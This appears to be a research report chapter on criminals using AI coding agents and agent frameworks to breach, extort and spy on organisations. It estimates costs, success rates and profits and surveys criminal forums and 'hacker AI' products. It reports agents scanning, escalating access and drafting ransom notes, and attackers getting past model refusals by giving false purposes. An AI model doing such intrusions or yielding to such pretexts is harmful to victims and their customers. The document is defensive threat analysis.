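The scam operations in Cambodia used chatbots mostly to write and translate messages. Since 2025, other criminals have used coding agents to attack companies. These agents, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms sell to programmers, can run commands and read files inside a victim's network just as they can on a programmer's computer. Investigators have documented such break-ins at dozens of organisations, but there is evidence of ransom payments to only one group of attackers.

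### One operator and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, for data extortion. Within about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude Code did most of the technical work. It scanned thousands of systems that employees use to log in remotely and picked out vulnerable ones. Inside a network, it collected passwords, identified the most important machines and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. It then copied and sorted data, including bank details and patient records. It used victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned their finances, number of employees and the regulations that applied to them.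 It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing people named in it.

The person set up the operation and gave the agent a file of standing instructions, which contained their preferred methods, rules for choosing between targets and a false account of the work's purpose. Anthropic considers the file only a guide, and reports that the agent still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. Anthropic does not say who negotiated with the victims or collected the money.

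In the ransom notes, the extortionist demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, and gave victims two or three days to pay. How much they paid is unknown. If 28% of the 17 victims had paid, the rate among ransomware victims in 2025, and each of those had paid that year's median of $59,565, the total would have been about $280,000. The real figure could easily be zero, since an unknown extortionist has no record of keeping promises to delete data. But even a tenth of that total would have paid for more than 450 of the most expensive runs in AISI's tests of long hacking tasks. Whether the operation made money probably depended much more on the victims' willingness to pay than on the price of the model.

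Anthropic has mixed motives in publishing such cases, because they embarrass the company but also advertise how capable its product is and how closely it watches for misuse. The ransom notes and profit plans it published are simulations, so outsiders cannot judge how good the originals were. Anthropic judges that one operator can now have the impact of a whole criminal team, but it did not compare the operation with a team's work.

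### A spying campaign that did not need to pay

Three months later, Anthropic disclosed another campaign that used Claude Code. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. According to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025), they selected high-value targets by hand, mainly technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

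Spies and extortionists can use the same agent in much the same way, but extortionists need to make a profit. A government may accept 27 failures in 30 attempts if one of the three successes yields a secret it wants, and it does not have to sell the secret or launder a ransom. An extortionist has to cover the cost of the failures with payments from victims, but does not need to break into any particular company and can move on to an easier one. The espionage campaign is therefore good evidence that agents can help break into well-chosen targets, but weak evidence about whether extortion with them is profitable.

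### Two hundred customers through one provider

By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals, political activists and lone individuals using the methods of the espionage campaign. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large-scale data theft and threats to leak what it steals. The affiliates had their own tools and procedures, but Anthropic considers them part of the same overall operation.

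AI agents did nearly all of the work in one affiliate's thefts. The affiliate broke into a company that provides online software to other businesses and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens (data that keeps a user signed in) from over 40 companies in about 34 hours.

The tokens appear to have come from a single store of active logins, rather than from 40 separate break-ins in a day and a half. The number of companies they covered depended on how many customers' logins were in that store. An ordinary program can copy such a store once an attacker has found it, so the agent probably saved more time in finding the data and working out how the provider's systems fitted together. Anthropic does not say how many of the 40 companies the affiliate went on to rob.

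In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In a separate one, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay.

A French-speaking affiliate's attacks show how agents can change the economics of choosing targets. The affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that developers had left inside. Most of the breaches linked to the affiliate began with keys from this search or from a second search for stolen keys. Searching apps is a scalable attack in Herley's sense, because searching another 1,000 costs almost nothing. Using a key was previously non-scalable, because somebody had to learn how each victim's systems worked.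 Anthropic reports that the operators often did not understand those systems and left the details to the agent. It concludes that an unusual or obscure setup no longer protects a company, much as Carlini and colleagues expected for obscure software.

The affiliates also avoided paying for the model by stealing API keys, the codes that identify a customer to an AI service, so the service billed the keys' owners for the attacks. One stolen key worked for about three weeks. In the earlier example of a thief searching smart contracts, a free model would lower the break-even theft from $10,000 to about $5,700. The real saving would be smaller, because the thief has to find the keys first and loses them when the owner notices.

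Anthropic gives little information about how much the attackers earned. One attacker claimed to have received bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A separate Russian-speaking group asked between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of data from one victim.

### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from one stage to the next, and scale is how many victims the attacker can handle at once. Anthropic uses depth more loosely, to mean both how far attackers can reach into their targets' systems and how much technical knowledge they can draw on.

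Logs are a good source for the speed and scale of an attack, because they record when it began, when it ended and which systems the attacker entered. Depth is harder to count, although an investigator could record how much control the attacker gained over each system. However, all of these describe what happened with AI. To measure uplift, an investigator also needs to know what the same people would have done without it. For speed, the calculation would be

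speed uplift = hours needed without AI / hours needed with AI

The cloud takeover took about three hours. The uplift is 10 if the same attacker would have needed 30 hours without an agent, but about 1.3 if an experienced affiliate with ready-made programs would have needed four. The logs don't show how long the attack would have taken without an agent. For that comparison, Anthropic relies on its analysts' judgement that a year earlier such campaigns would have required many skilled operators and specialist knowledge. The analysts are well placed to judge, but they give no estimate in hours or people. Anthropic also acknowledges that criminals were stealing data, selling it and extorting its owners before AI.

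Harm is even harder to compare. Some of these victims might have escaped without AI, in which case all of their losses count as uplift. Others had left a working key in a public app, and another thief might have found it a week later. If so, the agent changed who committed the crime and when, but added little to the damage.

Investigators could make a better comparison by looking at an affiliate's thefts before and after the affiliate began using an agent, though the affiliate would also have gained experience in the meantime. Researchers could also give two groups of similar skill the same simulated network and let only one use an agent. AISI's estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours to take over its simulated company network is a start, but it covers only one kind of expert on one network.

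In several of the most serious compromises, a person directed every step, so more independent agents do not necessarily cause more harm. People still choose the targets, review the results and turn stolen data into money. Anthropic concludes that agents make attacks cheaper but leave the possible payoff largely unchanged, which makes previously marginal targets worth attacking. If so, the number of victims could rise much faster than criminals' income, because the new victims would have less to take.

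Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and novel, so we cannot use them to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The number of attempts is known for only a few. In one of these, a lone French-speaking activist with stolen API keys got into at least 14 of 42 organisations on a target list. That is a high success rate, but the activist wanted to expose political opponents, not to make money, and a less successful campaign might not have been included in the report.

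### A careless attacker with a stolen agent

Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. A case from outside the company partly tests that conclusion. OALABS Research published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* in June 2026, after an acquaintance of the researchers found an intruder on a server. The intruder had been running Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex there to attack other companies. The server's owner copied the intruder's files, which included more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

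The attacker had not paid for Claude. They had copied the entire installation from a web developer whose server had been broken into in February. Other stolen copies among the files suggest that the attacker did this routinely.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker often gave only vague instructions. Claude then looked for exposed services, identified possible weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them and collected the data. The attacker also carelessly asked Claude to improve their CV, which contained their full name and education history.

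The attacker's vague instructions are weaker evidence of low skill than they seem, because experts also write short instructions when an agent can fill in the rest. The Aur0ra gang, which had an experienced member, gave its agent orders such as "Find any working passwords". The attacker also had a habit of stealing other people's agents, which suggests they were not a complete beginner. The case shows that someone who made elementary mistakes could still get into at least 14 companies with an agent doing much of the technical work, but not that anyone with a chatbot could do the same.

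This attacker seems to have struggled to make money. After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report that estimated what the stolen data was worth, and it later ranked the victims in a document called "Goldmine". The attacker eventually got a list of ways to make money, including extortion, selling access and business email compromise. The logs contain no confirmation that any of them worked. Brokers charge an average of $439 for access to a network, so selling access to 14 companies would have brought in about $6,100 if the attacker had found buyers.

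The agents' safeguards rarely interrupted the attacker's work. Claude blocked nine requests and Codex one, and in most cases the attacker got round the block by misrepresenting the work's purpose. Most blocks came when the attacker asked how to make money from stolen data. Security professionals also look for weaknesses in their clients' systems, but have no reason to sell the data they find there. OALABS Research opposes stricter refusals, partly because Claude also blocked OALABS researchers while they were building a program to analyse the logs.

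### An experienced gang, perhaps 30% to 50% faster

Aur0ra, a ransomware gang that emerged in 2026, accidentally left a server open to the internet. The security company Gambit found the server and read 28 chat sessions between the gang and a coding agent from Cursor, which SpaceX now owns. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reuters examined parts of the logs and identified six victims, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products and a title insurer in Louisiana, according to its report in Claims Journal.

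Victim counts differ because they cover different things. Reuters reported break-ins at seven or more firms, while eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* (2026) says the gang used the agent against ten organisations. CloudSEK (2026), another security company that studied the server, counted more than 20 victims, whether or not the gang used AI against them.

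CloudSEK describes a criminal who followed the same routine in each network and had written some of their own tools. The agent had a smaller role than in the OALABS case. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026), the hackers gave it passwords or an existing way into each company, then had it explore the network and try to gain more control. Most of its commands failed at first. Some worked after repeated changes, and others never did.

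The agent could fail several times inside a real company and still succeed later, whereas the Princeton experiment assumed that an attacker gets only one try at a target that cannot be reset. A single-attempt score therefore probably understates what an agent can do in a poorly monitored network, though companies with better monitoring might have noticed the failures.

Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the agent probably made the hackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster" by sparing them manual work. This is an expert's impression from reading the logs, not a timed comparison, and Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins. If the whole operation ran that much faster, the gang could attack 13 to 15 companies in the time it used to take to attack ten. But the agent helped only with some stages. If those stages take up half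 of the gang's time, and negotiation, laundering and other tasks the rest, working 50% faster on them would let the gang attack only 20% more companies.

Aur0ra is also the only case here with evidence of payment. CloudSEK recovered a key from the gang's ransomware and used it to read a negotiation that had ended in a settlement. CloudSEK and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, identified two confirmed payments to the gang and two more that probably came from other victims. The wallet given to the victim in the negotiation held 7 bitcoin. CloudSEK thinks the money came from several victims, although one large ransom could also explain it.

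The hacker kept only part of the traced payments. Each was split in two, with the smaller part ranging from 21% to 46%, and CloudSEK learned from other sources that the gang negotiates the affiliate's share for each victim. CloudSEK does not say whether the agent helped in the attacks on the victims who paid. The hacker could already break into companies without AI, so the payments show that a gang using an agent can make money, but not that it made money because of the agent.

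Gambit and CloudSEK sell security services, so both could benefit from the attention that a story about AI attracts. The Aur0ra evidence is still stronger than most, because Reuters checked part of it and two companies investigated the server. CloudSEK treats the agent mainly as a planning aid, although it had as much to gain from an AI story as Gambit.

### Cases that surfaced because attackers made mistakes

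The attacker in the OALABS case left logs on someone else's server, where the owner found them, and Aur0ra left its own server open to the internet. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, has assembled a larger collection of logs exposed by similar mistakes. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels in the collection mostly used closed models. This is partly because the logs include records from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Someone running an open-weight model through other software would be less likely to appear.

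Criminals who avoid such mistakes are missing from these collections. They are probably more skilled on average and may earn more, so the exposed logs could make AI-assisted crime look more amateurish and less profitable than it is.

Anthropic can find misuse by monitoring Claude accounts, even when the attacker has not exposed any logs. But it sees only what people do with Claude, and can easily miss what happens after the data is stolen. Its analysis of 832 banned accounts, summarised in Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), is broader but has the same limitation.

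### Ready-made scaffolding, and no sign of fine-tuning

These attackers used commercially available models, mostly through ordinary coding software. None of the investigators reports that the attackers fine-tuned a model.

| Operation | Model | Software around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Claude | Claude Code |
| ShinyHunters-linked thefts | Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | Agents combined with the affiliates' own tools |
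| OALABS case | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Code and Codex |
| Aur0ra | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cursor's agent |

The attackers mostly added instructions, tools and saved notes. The 2025 extortionist wrote a file of preferred methods, and other groups in Anthropic's September report wrote reusable procedures for their agents. Some did not have to build the attack software, because publicly available frameworks now provide much of the scaffolding that the espionage group used in 2025. In these cases, the most useful cheap improvement was to connect an existing model to tools and let it keep working. In hacking tests, too, long runs help recent models more than a small amount of fine-tuning does.

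These cases show that criminals can do without fine-tuning, but not that they rarely use it. Claude and GPT-5.2-Codex are closed models, so these attackers could not have retrained them on their own computers. A gang that had fine-tuned an open-weight model would have left no record with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The attackers did not need the best models either. The attacker OALABS studied used models at least one generation behind the leading ones. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable or Mythos models in the period it covered, and cites their safeguards. The finding may also reflect that those models were newer and that Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

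When criminals depend on a closed model, its developer can close their accounts and warn victims, as Anthropic did in the ShinyHunters cases. Stolen API keys already make this harder, because the attack appears under a legitimate customer's name. OALABS Research thinks attackers could probably do the same work with less restricted models such as Kimi. Moonshot has since released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, and someone running it on their own computers would have no account for a developer to close.

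## The autumn 2026 campaign against 1,200 websites

Most attackers in the earlier cases targeted no more than a few dozen companies. On September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking criminal began using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had got into roughly 100, using an estimated $5,000 worth of tokens. Snorre Fagerland described the campaign for the security company NorForge in *Inside Cairn* (2026). Reuters identified the victims from the same records, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

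### What the operator did, and how it came to light

The attacker used Cairn, a free, open-source program that coordinates several language model agents. Attackers have adopted it for the same reason as penetration testers, who have a client's permission to attack its systems and find weaknesses. Its developer says it is a general problem-solving tool and was not designed for attacks. The user gives Cairn a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover on a shared board, use the board to choose their next step, and continue until they reach the goal or run out of options. The user can also post hints there.

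The agents appear to have run on a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Claude Code. The operator's instructions listed some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland thinks that software then fed the targets to the agents. According to one typical task, the targets were real shops in the four countries with traffic within a set range, and an automated browser had already confirmed that each one accepted orders. Herley had pointed out that attackers need an easily observed sign of which targets are worth the effort, and a working checkout is a good one for attackers who want payment data.

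After that the agents did nearly all the work. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to exploit a subtle flaw in it. Some of this impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost three decades.

Cairn's control panel is a web page, and this attacker left 14 of them open to anyone who found the address. In September, Gambit, the company that had found Aur0ra's server, reported that another criminal was using Cairn. Fagerland then searched for open panels and, from about October 2, found more than 20 that were probably in criminal use. Other open panels belonged to legitimate testers and exposed their clients' weaknesses. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), the criminals' panels contained hundreds of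 their victims' passwords and keys, and an automated check classed 11% of them as valid. Another criminal who found these panels could have used any that worked without paying for them.

### Fifty dollars a breach

The published totals give three simple figures:

cost per target = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4.17

success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8.3%

cost per breach = $5,000 / 100 = $50

For each site the agents got into, they failed at about 11 others, so roughly $46 of every $50 was spent on failed attempts. The attacker evidently accepted that ratio, though it might be unworkable for someone who was on a salary or needed to avoid notice.

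These figures are estimates rather than billed amounts, as NorForge could not see how many tokens the agents had used. It estimated about $5 per project, including projects that failed or stopped early, and a success rate of about 10%, which also gives $50 per breach. Radar Digital reports that NorForge acknowledged considerable uncertainty. If the estimate is five times too low, a breach would cost $250, still well below the $439 that brokers charge on average for access to a company's network.

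The count of breaches is also less reliable than it appears. NorForge checked some of the compromised sites directly, but Cairn marks a project as finished when its agents report reaching the goal, and different attackers set different goals. SharkNinja and two smaller businesses confirmed break-ins. Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no sign that sensitive information was accessed, and Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Other companies in the records did not reply to Reuters.

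A successful break-in took just under 23 hours on average. A hundred of them add up to about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person, without counting the failures. This explains why nobody had run a campaign like this by hand against mid-sized shops. The agents did not necessarily save a year of labour, though, since a skilled intruder might have given up on most of these sites within an hour or found the same flaw much sooner.

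### What the break-ins might have earned

Carlini and colleagues' formula for the value of an attack includes the number of victims, the profit from each victim and the cost of the exploits. For this campaign, we have rough figures for the number of victims and the cost of the exploits, but not for the profit per victim, so we can't tell whether the campaign was profitable. Fagerland thinks the attacker wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems "for later monetization", which probably meant stealing customers' card details as they paid. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the attacker had taken.

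Some of the 100 sites would have been worth little. SharkNinja said its breached site was separate from its other systems and held only product support information. Where a site handled payments, the income would depend on how many customers used it before the owner noticed the breach, how many of their cards still worked and what a buyer would pay for them. Publicity probably reduced the income, because NorForge and Reuters were already warning the victims. The attacker also had to pay for servers and would have to launder any income.

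Selling access to all 100 sites at the brokers' average price would have earned the attacker $43,900, nearly nine times the estimated model cost. This figure is optimistic because the average is for access to company networks, which are usually worth more to a buyer than a single website.

Fagerland began searching after the discovery of a similar campaign, which shows what later income could look like. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructed that campaign from the criminal's server. Between September 10 and 15, the operator launched 105 attack projects with Cairn and two other open-source programs, and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. At $25 per target, the attacks cost about $2,600 in total, or $97 per breach. The cost for individual companies ranged from $3.13 to $79.31, according to InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою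 ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026). It is not known whether the same person ran both campaigns.

This operator stole at least 600,000 unexpired cards. The activity went back to July, so getting them may have taken more than the spending in those six days. But selling the cards at five cents each would have covered even ten times that spending on models, about $26,000. It is unknown whether anyone bought them.

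All 600,000 cards came from two companies, and most of the other break-ins may have earned nothing. The simulated cryptocurrency thefts were similarly uneven, with one or two contracts accounting for most of the money. The average cost per breach is therefore a poor guide to profit. With 100 breaches, the attacker NorForge watched might have found several rich victims or none. Victims can also lose more than the criminal gains. In one break-in Gambit studied, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the company's data.

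### Whether 8% is typical

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another Chinese-speaking attacker who had used an agent built on DeepSeek. News reports suggested a success rate far below 8%. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) opens by saying that an autonomous system scanned more than 460 targets and breached at least three organisations, which would be a success rate of about 0.7%.

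According to Unit 42's own account, however, the attacker used both manual and autonomous methods against the 460 targets. The attacker stole the data from the three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems, all by hand. In the one autonomous session that Unit 42 recovered, the agent looked for systems with recently published flaws, moved on when the first kind proved unpromising, and found three vulnerable installations of another product. It broke into none of them because a login protected the feature it needed.

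Even the overall rate is uncertain. Counting all 14 confirmed systems gives about 3%, but the attacker had deleted a list of further targets before Unit 42 arrived, so the total number of attempts is unknown. The agent exposed the operation by sharing the attacker's whole working folder on the open internet.

Another group that used Cairn had much more success. It ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and got into or took data from ten of them (Zorz, 2026, *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*). Unit 42, which also investigated this case, thinks with moderate confidence that the group's purpose was to collect intelligence for China. The agents ran on models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, and the attackers switched to a stronger DeepSeek model for targets that had resisted a cheaper one.

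| Campaign | Targets | Breached | Success rate | Model cost per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge's case, from September 25 | Over 1,200 | About 100 | 8% | About $50 |
| Gambit's case, September 10–15 | 105 projects | At least 27 | 26% | About $97 |
| Cairn espionage, August–September | At least 19 | 10 | 53% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek case, all methods | Over 460 | 14 systems | 3% | Not reported |

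There is no typical success rate, and differences in method plausibly explain most of the variation. The spies chose a small number of organisations, tried some of them more than once and in at least one case started with passwords already collected. Their longest operations ran for more than 50 hours. The DeepSeek agent spent minutes checking many systems for particular flaws. The attacker in NorForge's case made a fairly long, cheap attempt on each of many shops, and 8% is a believable result for that approach. Gambit's higher rate came with higher spending per target, but it may also reflect a looser definition of a breach.

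All four operations were discovered because someone left a server or panel open. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the panels and assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs. Within a month, Unit 42 and Amazon had each described an exposed Cairn operation that they linked to China, so professionals evidently make this mistake too. Attackers who do secure their panels may have quite different success rates from these four.

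### A rise in attacks, and how much of it is due to AI

Officials in several countries reported more attacks that autumn. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

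The clearest figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven.

The regulator counted reports, but the belief that many of these breaches involved AI is a judgement. It is harder to check because a stolen password looks the same in a log whether a person or an agent typed it. The number of reports can also rise without more attacks. The ShinyHunters affiliate took data from about 200 companies by breaking into one provider, and each company might have had to notify a regulator. The campaign NorForge studied breached only about 100 sites across four countries, so it can't explain much of the Japanese increase by itself.

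*Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to document attacks with Cairn. Attackers were probably using Cairn more, but researchers had also learned where to look, as Fagerland did after reading about Gambit's discovery.

Still, AI probably caused some of the rise. Investigators who read the agents' own records in several campaigns found a few people attacking far more organisations at once than they could have managed by hand. Cairn is one of several such tools. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers another. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI issued an alert in mid-November about a third, Artex, which attackers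 had used against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. That warning describes the targets but does not measure how many attacks succeeded or how much money was lost.

The NCSC's remark about resold access is also relevant to cost. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October, attackers broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding service, and spent users' money, in some cases as much as $1,700. At $50 a breach, $1,700 would pay for 34 breaches. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that agents that run day and night for a fraction of the cost of human attackers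 change the economics of breaking into systems. The $50 figure supports his claim about the cost of breaking in, but it isn't evidence of the price of a stolen card.

### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the most profitable hack of the autumn, which was very different from this campaign. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The theft was worth more than seven times all the ransomware payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

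AI played a part in the theft, but people disagree about how much it mattered. According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's own AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. If Segal is right, the theft shows the danger of giving an AI tool access to valuable systems but is hardly evidence that AI made the thieves more capable.

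The Binance theft was so much larger than the other cases that including it in a table of "AI-related" losses would mislead anyone who used the table to estimate what cheap agents earn. Whether the model costs $50 or $50,000 makes no practical difference to a theft of that size, but the cost matters more to a criminal who hopes to take a little from each of many shops. The Binance thieves needed patience, a way into one very rich organisation and a way to move billions of dollars afterwards, and North Korea's hackers had stolen cryptocurrency on a large scale before they had agents.

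### Whether ordinary security would have been enough

The NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Much evidence supports this. In the espionage campaign with Cairn, the agents mostly relied on weak passwords, known but unpatched flaws, and services that should not have been open to the internet. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks without making them more complex, and that patching, careful control of logins and exposing fewer systems still work. In the DeepSeek case, an ordinary login requirement stopped the agent.

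Amazon's case is the main exception. Starting on September 8, an attacker whom Amazon links to China used Cairn's agents to attack universities in East Asia. At one university, the agents spent 16 hours on a single server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, all without success. They then found a flaw in a medical imaging program, unknown to its developers, and exploited it within minutes. The attacker used the same flaw against a second university. Keeping the program off the public internet might have helped, but installing updates promptly would not have, because no update existed until Amazon told the developers about the flaw.

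CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, warned that an agent that finds and exploits a new flaw in minutes will finish before many security teams have looked at the alert. That's true of the last step, but these agents had already spent most of a day making conspicuous failed attempts. A university that was monitoring its logins had hours to notice them. Many organisations, however, have nobody monitoring overnight, when agents keep working.

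The NCSC's view is therefore sound advice for a single company. It is less useful for the public, since many people still do not replace weak passwords or install updates, despite having known for decades that they should. At $4.17 per target, an attacker can afford to try everyone and find those who have not. If better security halved the success rate in the shop campaign to about 4%, the cost per breach would only double, to $100. The rate would have to fall below 1% before the model cost alone exceeded the brokers' average price.

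Some victims also depend on other people's security habits. Cummins' possible breach was on a supplier's site, and a small shop usually runs on software that somebody else maintains. Exposing the attacker did not end the campaign either. After Gambit warned the victims and worked with Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, to block the attacker's servers, the attacker kept setting up new ones, InternetUA reported.

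## How widely criminals use AI

The autumn attacks came to light through a handful of exposed servers, which show what some criminals do with AI but not how many do it. For a broader picture, researchers at the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde studied the forums where criminals talk to one another. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found no evidence that AI had seriously disrupted the cybercrime underground by the end of 2025, and they advised governments and industry not to panic.

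### What members of criminal forums say

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre holds more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues searched them for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They read 3,203 threads closely: 300 from a random sample, 300 from a sample spread across topics, and 2,603 picked out by a small language model running on their own computers. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

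That small model was used to find threads about "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes it, or "vibe hacking", which applies the same approach to attacks. It labelled 97.3% of the threads "other", but that isn't the share of criminals who avoid AI. A thread about using a chatbot to write romance-scam messages could fall under "other", and so could one that matched the search only because it contained the word "model". The labels were also unreliable. About a fifth of the threads the model picked out had nothing to do with the subject, and it missed uses of AI that Hughes and colleagues found in their random and topic samples. They based their conclusions on what they read rather than on the percentage.

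Members who could already program said that chatbots saved them time on routine work, such as debugging, and often used them for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners gained little because they could not tell what was wrong when the code failed. The most successful criminal and semi-criminal uses came in schemes that already depended on volume, such as filling websites with text to earn advertising money, or running romance scams. Some of the smaller schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took hours of editing. Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of a member using a model to find a new software flaw, and no serious malware for sale with a model built into it.

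Members gave several reasons for not using AI more. Ready-made attack scripts are already cheap or free, so beginners have little need for a model to write one. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks, requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, were hard to find and stopped working within days. Open-weight models did not have this problem, but they needed expensive hardware, and members found them slower and less useful. Some members hesitated to use an AI-written attack they had not tested, and others worried about losing their own skills. Separately, romance scammers complained that some of the lonely people they preyed on now talked to chatbots instead.

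The finding about safeguards deserves some weight because Hughes and colleagues are otherwise critical of AI companies and acknowledge that it may seem surprising in a paper like theirs. The finding also fits TrendAI's earlier explanation of why criminals are slow to adopt AI. *Back to the Hype* (2024) argues that criminals want an easy life and avoid unfamiliar risks, so they switch to a new tool only if it earns them more than the one they already use.

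The sceptical case is weakest where it relies on the absence of AI guides and tools for sale. Hughes and colleagues reason that these would have appeared if members had found a profitable way to use AI, as they did with earlier criminal methods. But they also noticed that when members asked for certain automated tools, others told them to use the mainstream companies' agents. If an ordinary product works well enough, a criminal market for such tools may never develop.

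### WormGPT and its successors

A market did develop for chatbots that sellers advertised as built for crime. WormGPT appeared on underground forums in 2023. *New WormGPT Variants ‘keanu-WormGPT’ and ‘xzin0vich-WormGPT’ Rely on Grok and Mixtral* (Apostol, 2025) reports that it ran on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and closed in August 2023 after attracting press attention. Access cost €60 to €100 a month, according to Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025).

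TrendAI considered WormGPT the only criminal product that looked like a real model trained on malicious material. If so, it was an early attempt to make money by fine-tuning a model for crime, though it is doubtful that the training helped. Hughes and colleagues found a 2024 post by people who claimed to have developed a well-known criminal chatbot. They said it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get similar results from the same free model, GPT-J. The researchers removed the chatbot's name, but WormGPT was also built on GPT-J.

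Later sellers mostly skipped the training. TrendAI found products that passed a customer's question to an ordinary model along with a jailbreak. A demonstration video presented one of them, BlackhatGPT, as a new criminal model, but the program in the video sent its requests to OpenAI. Cato Networks, a security company, investigated two chatbots that used the WormGPT name in late 2024 and early 2025. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The Mixtral version had about 7,500 subscribers on Telegram, according to Information Security Buzz.

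Sellers still pass off ordinary language models as "hacker AI". Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, examined leaked source code from one such service and found an open Mistral model inside, according to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026). The model drew on publicly available security articles and had instructions to pose as an AI without restrictions. The advertised automatic scanning and virus-writing did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid. Access to such products sells for $60 to $700, so if each customer paid once, the service took in between $12,000 and $140,000.

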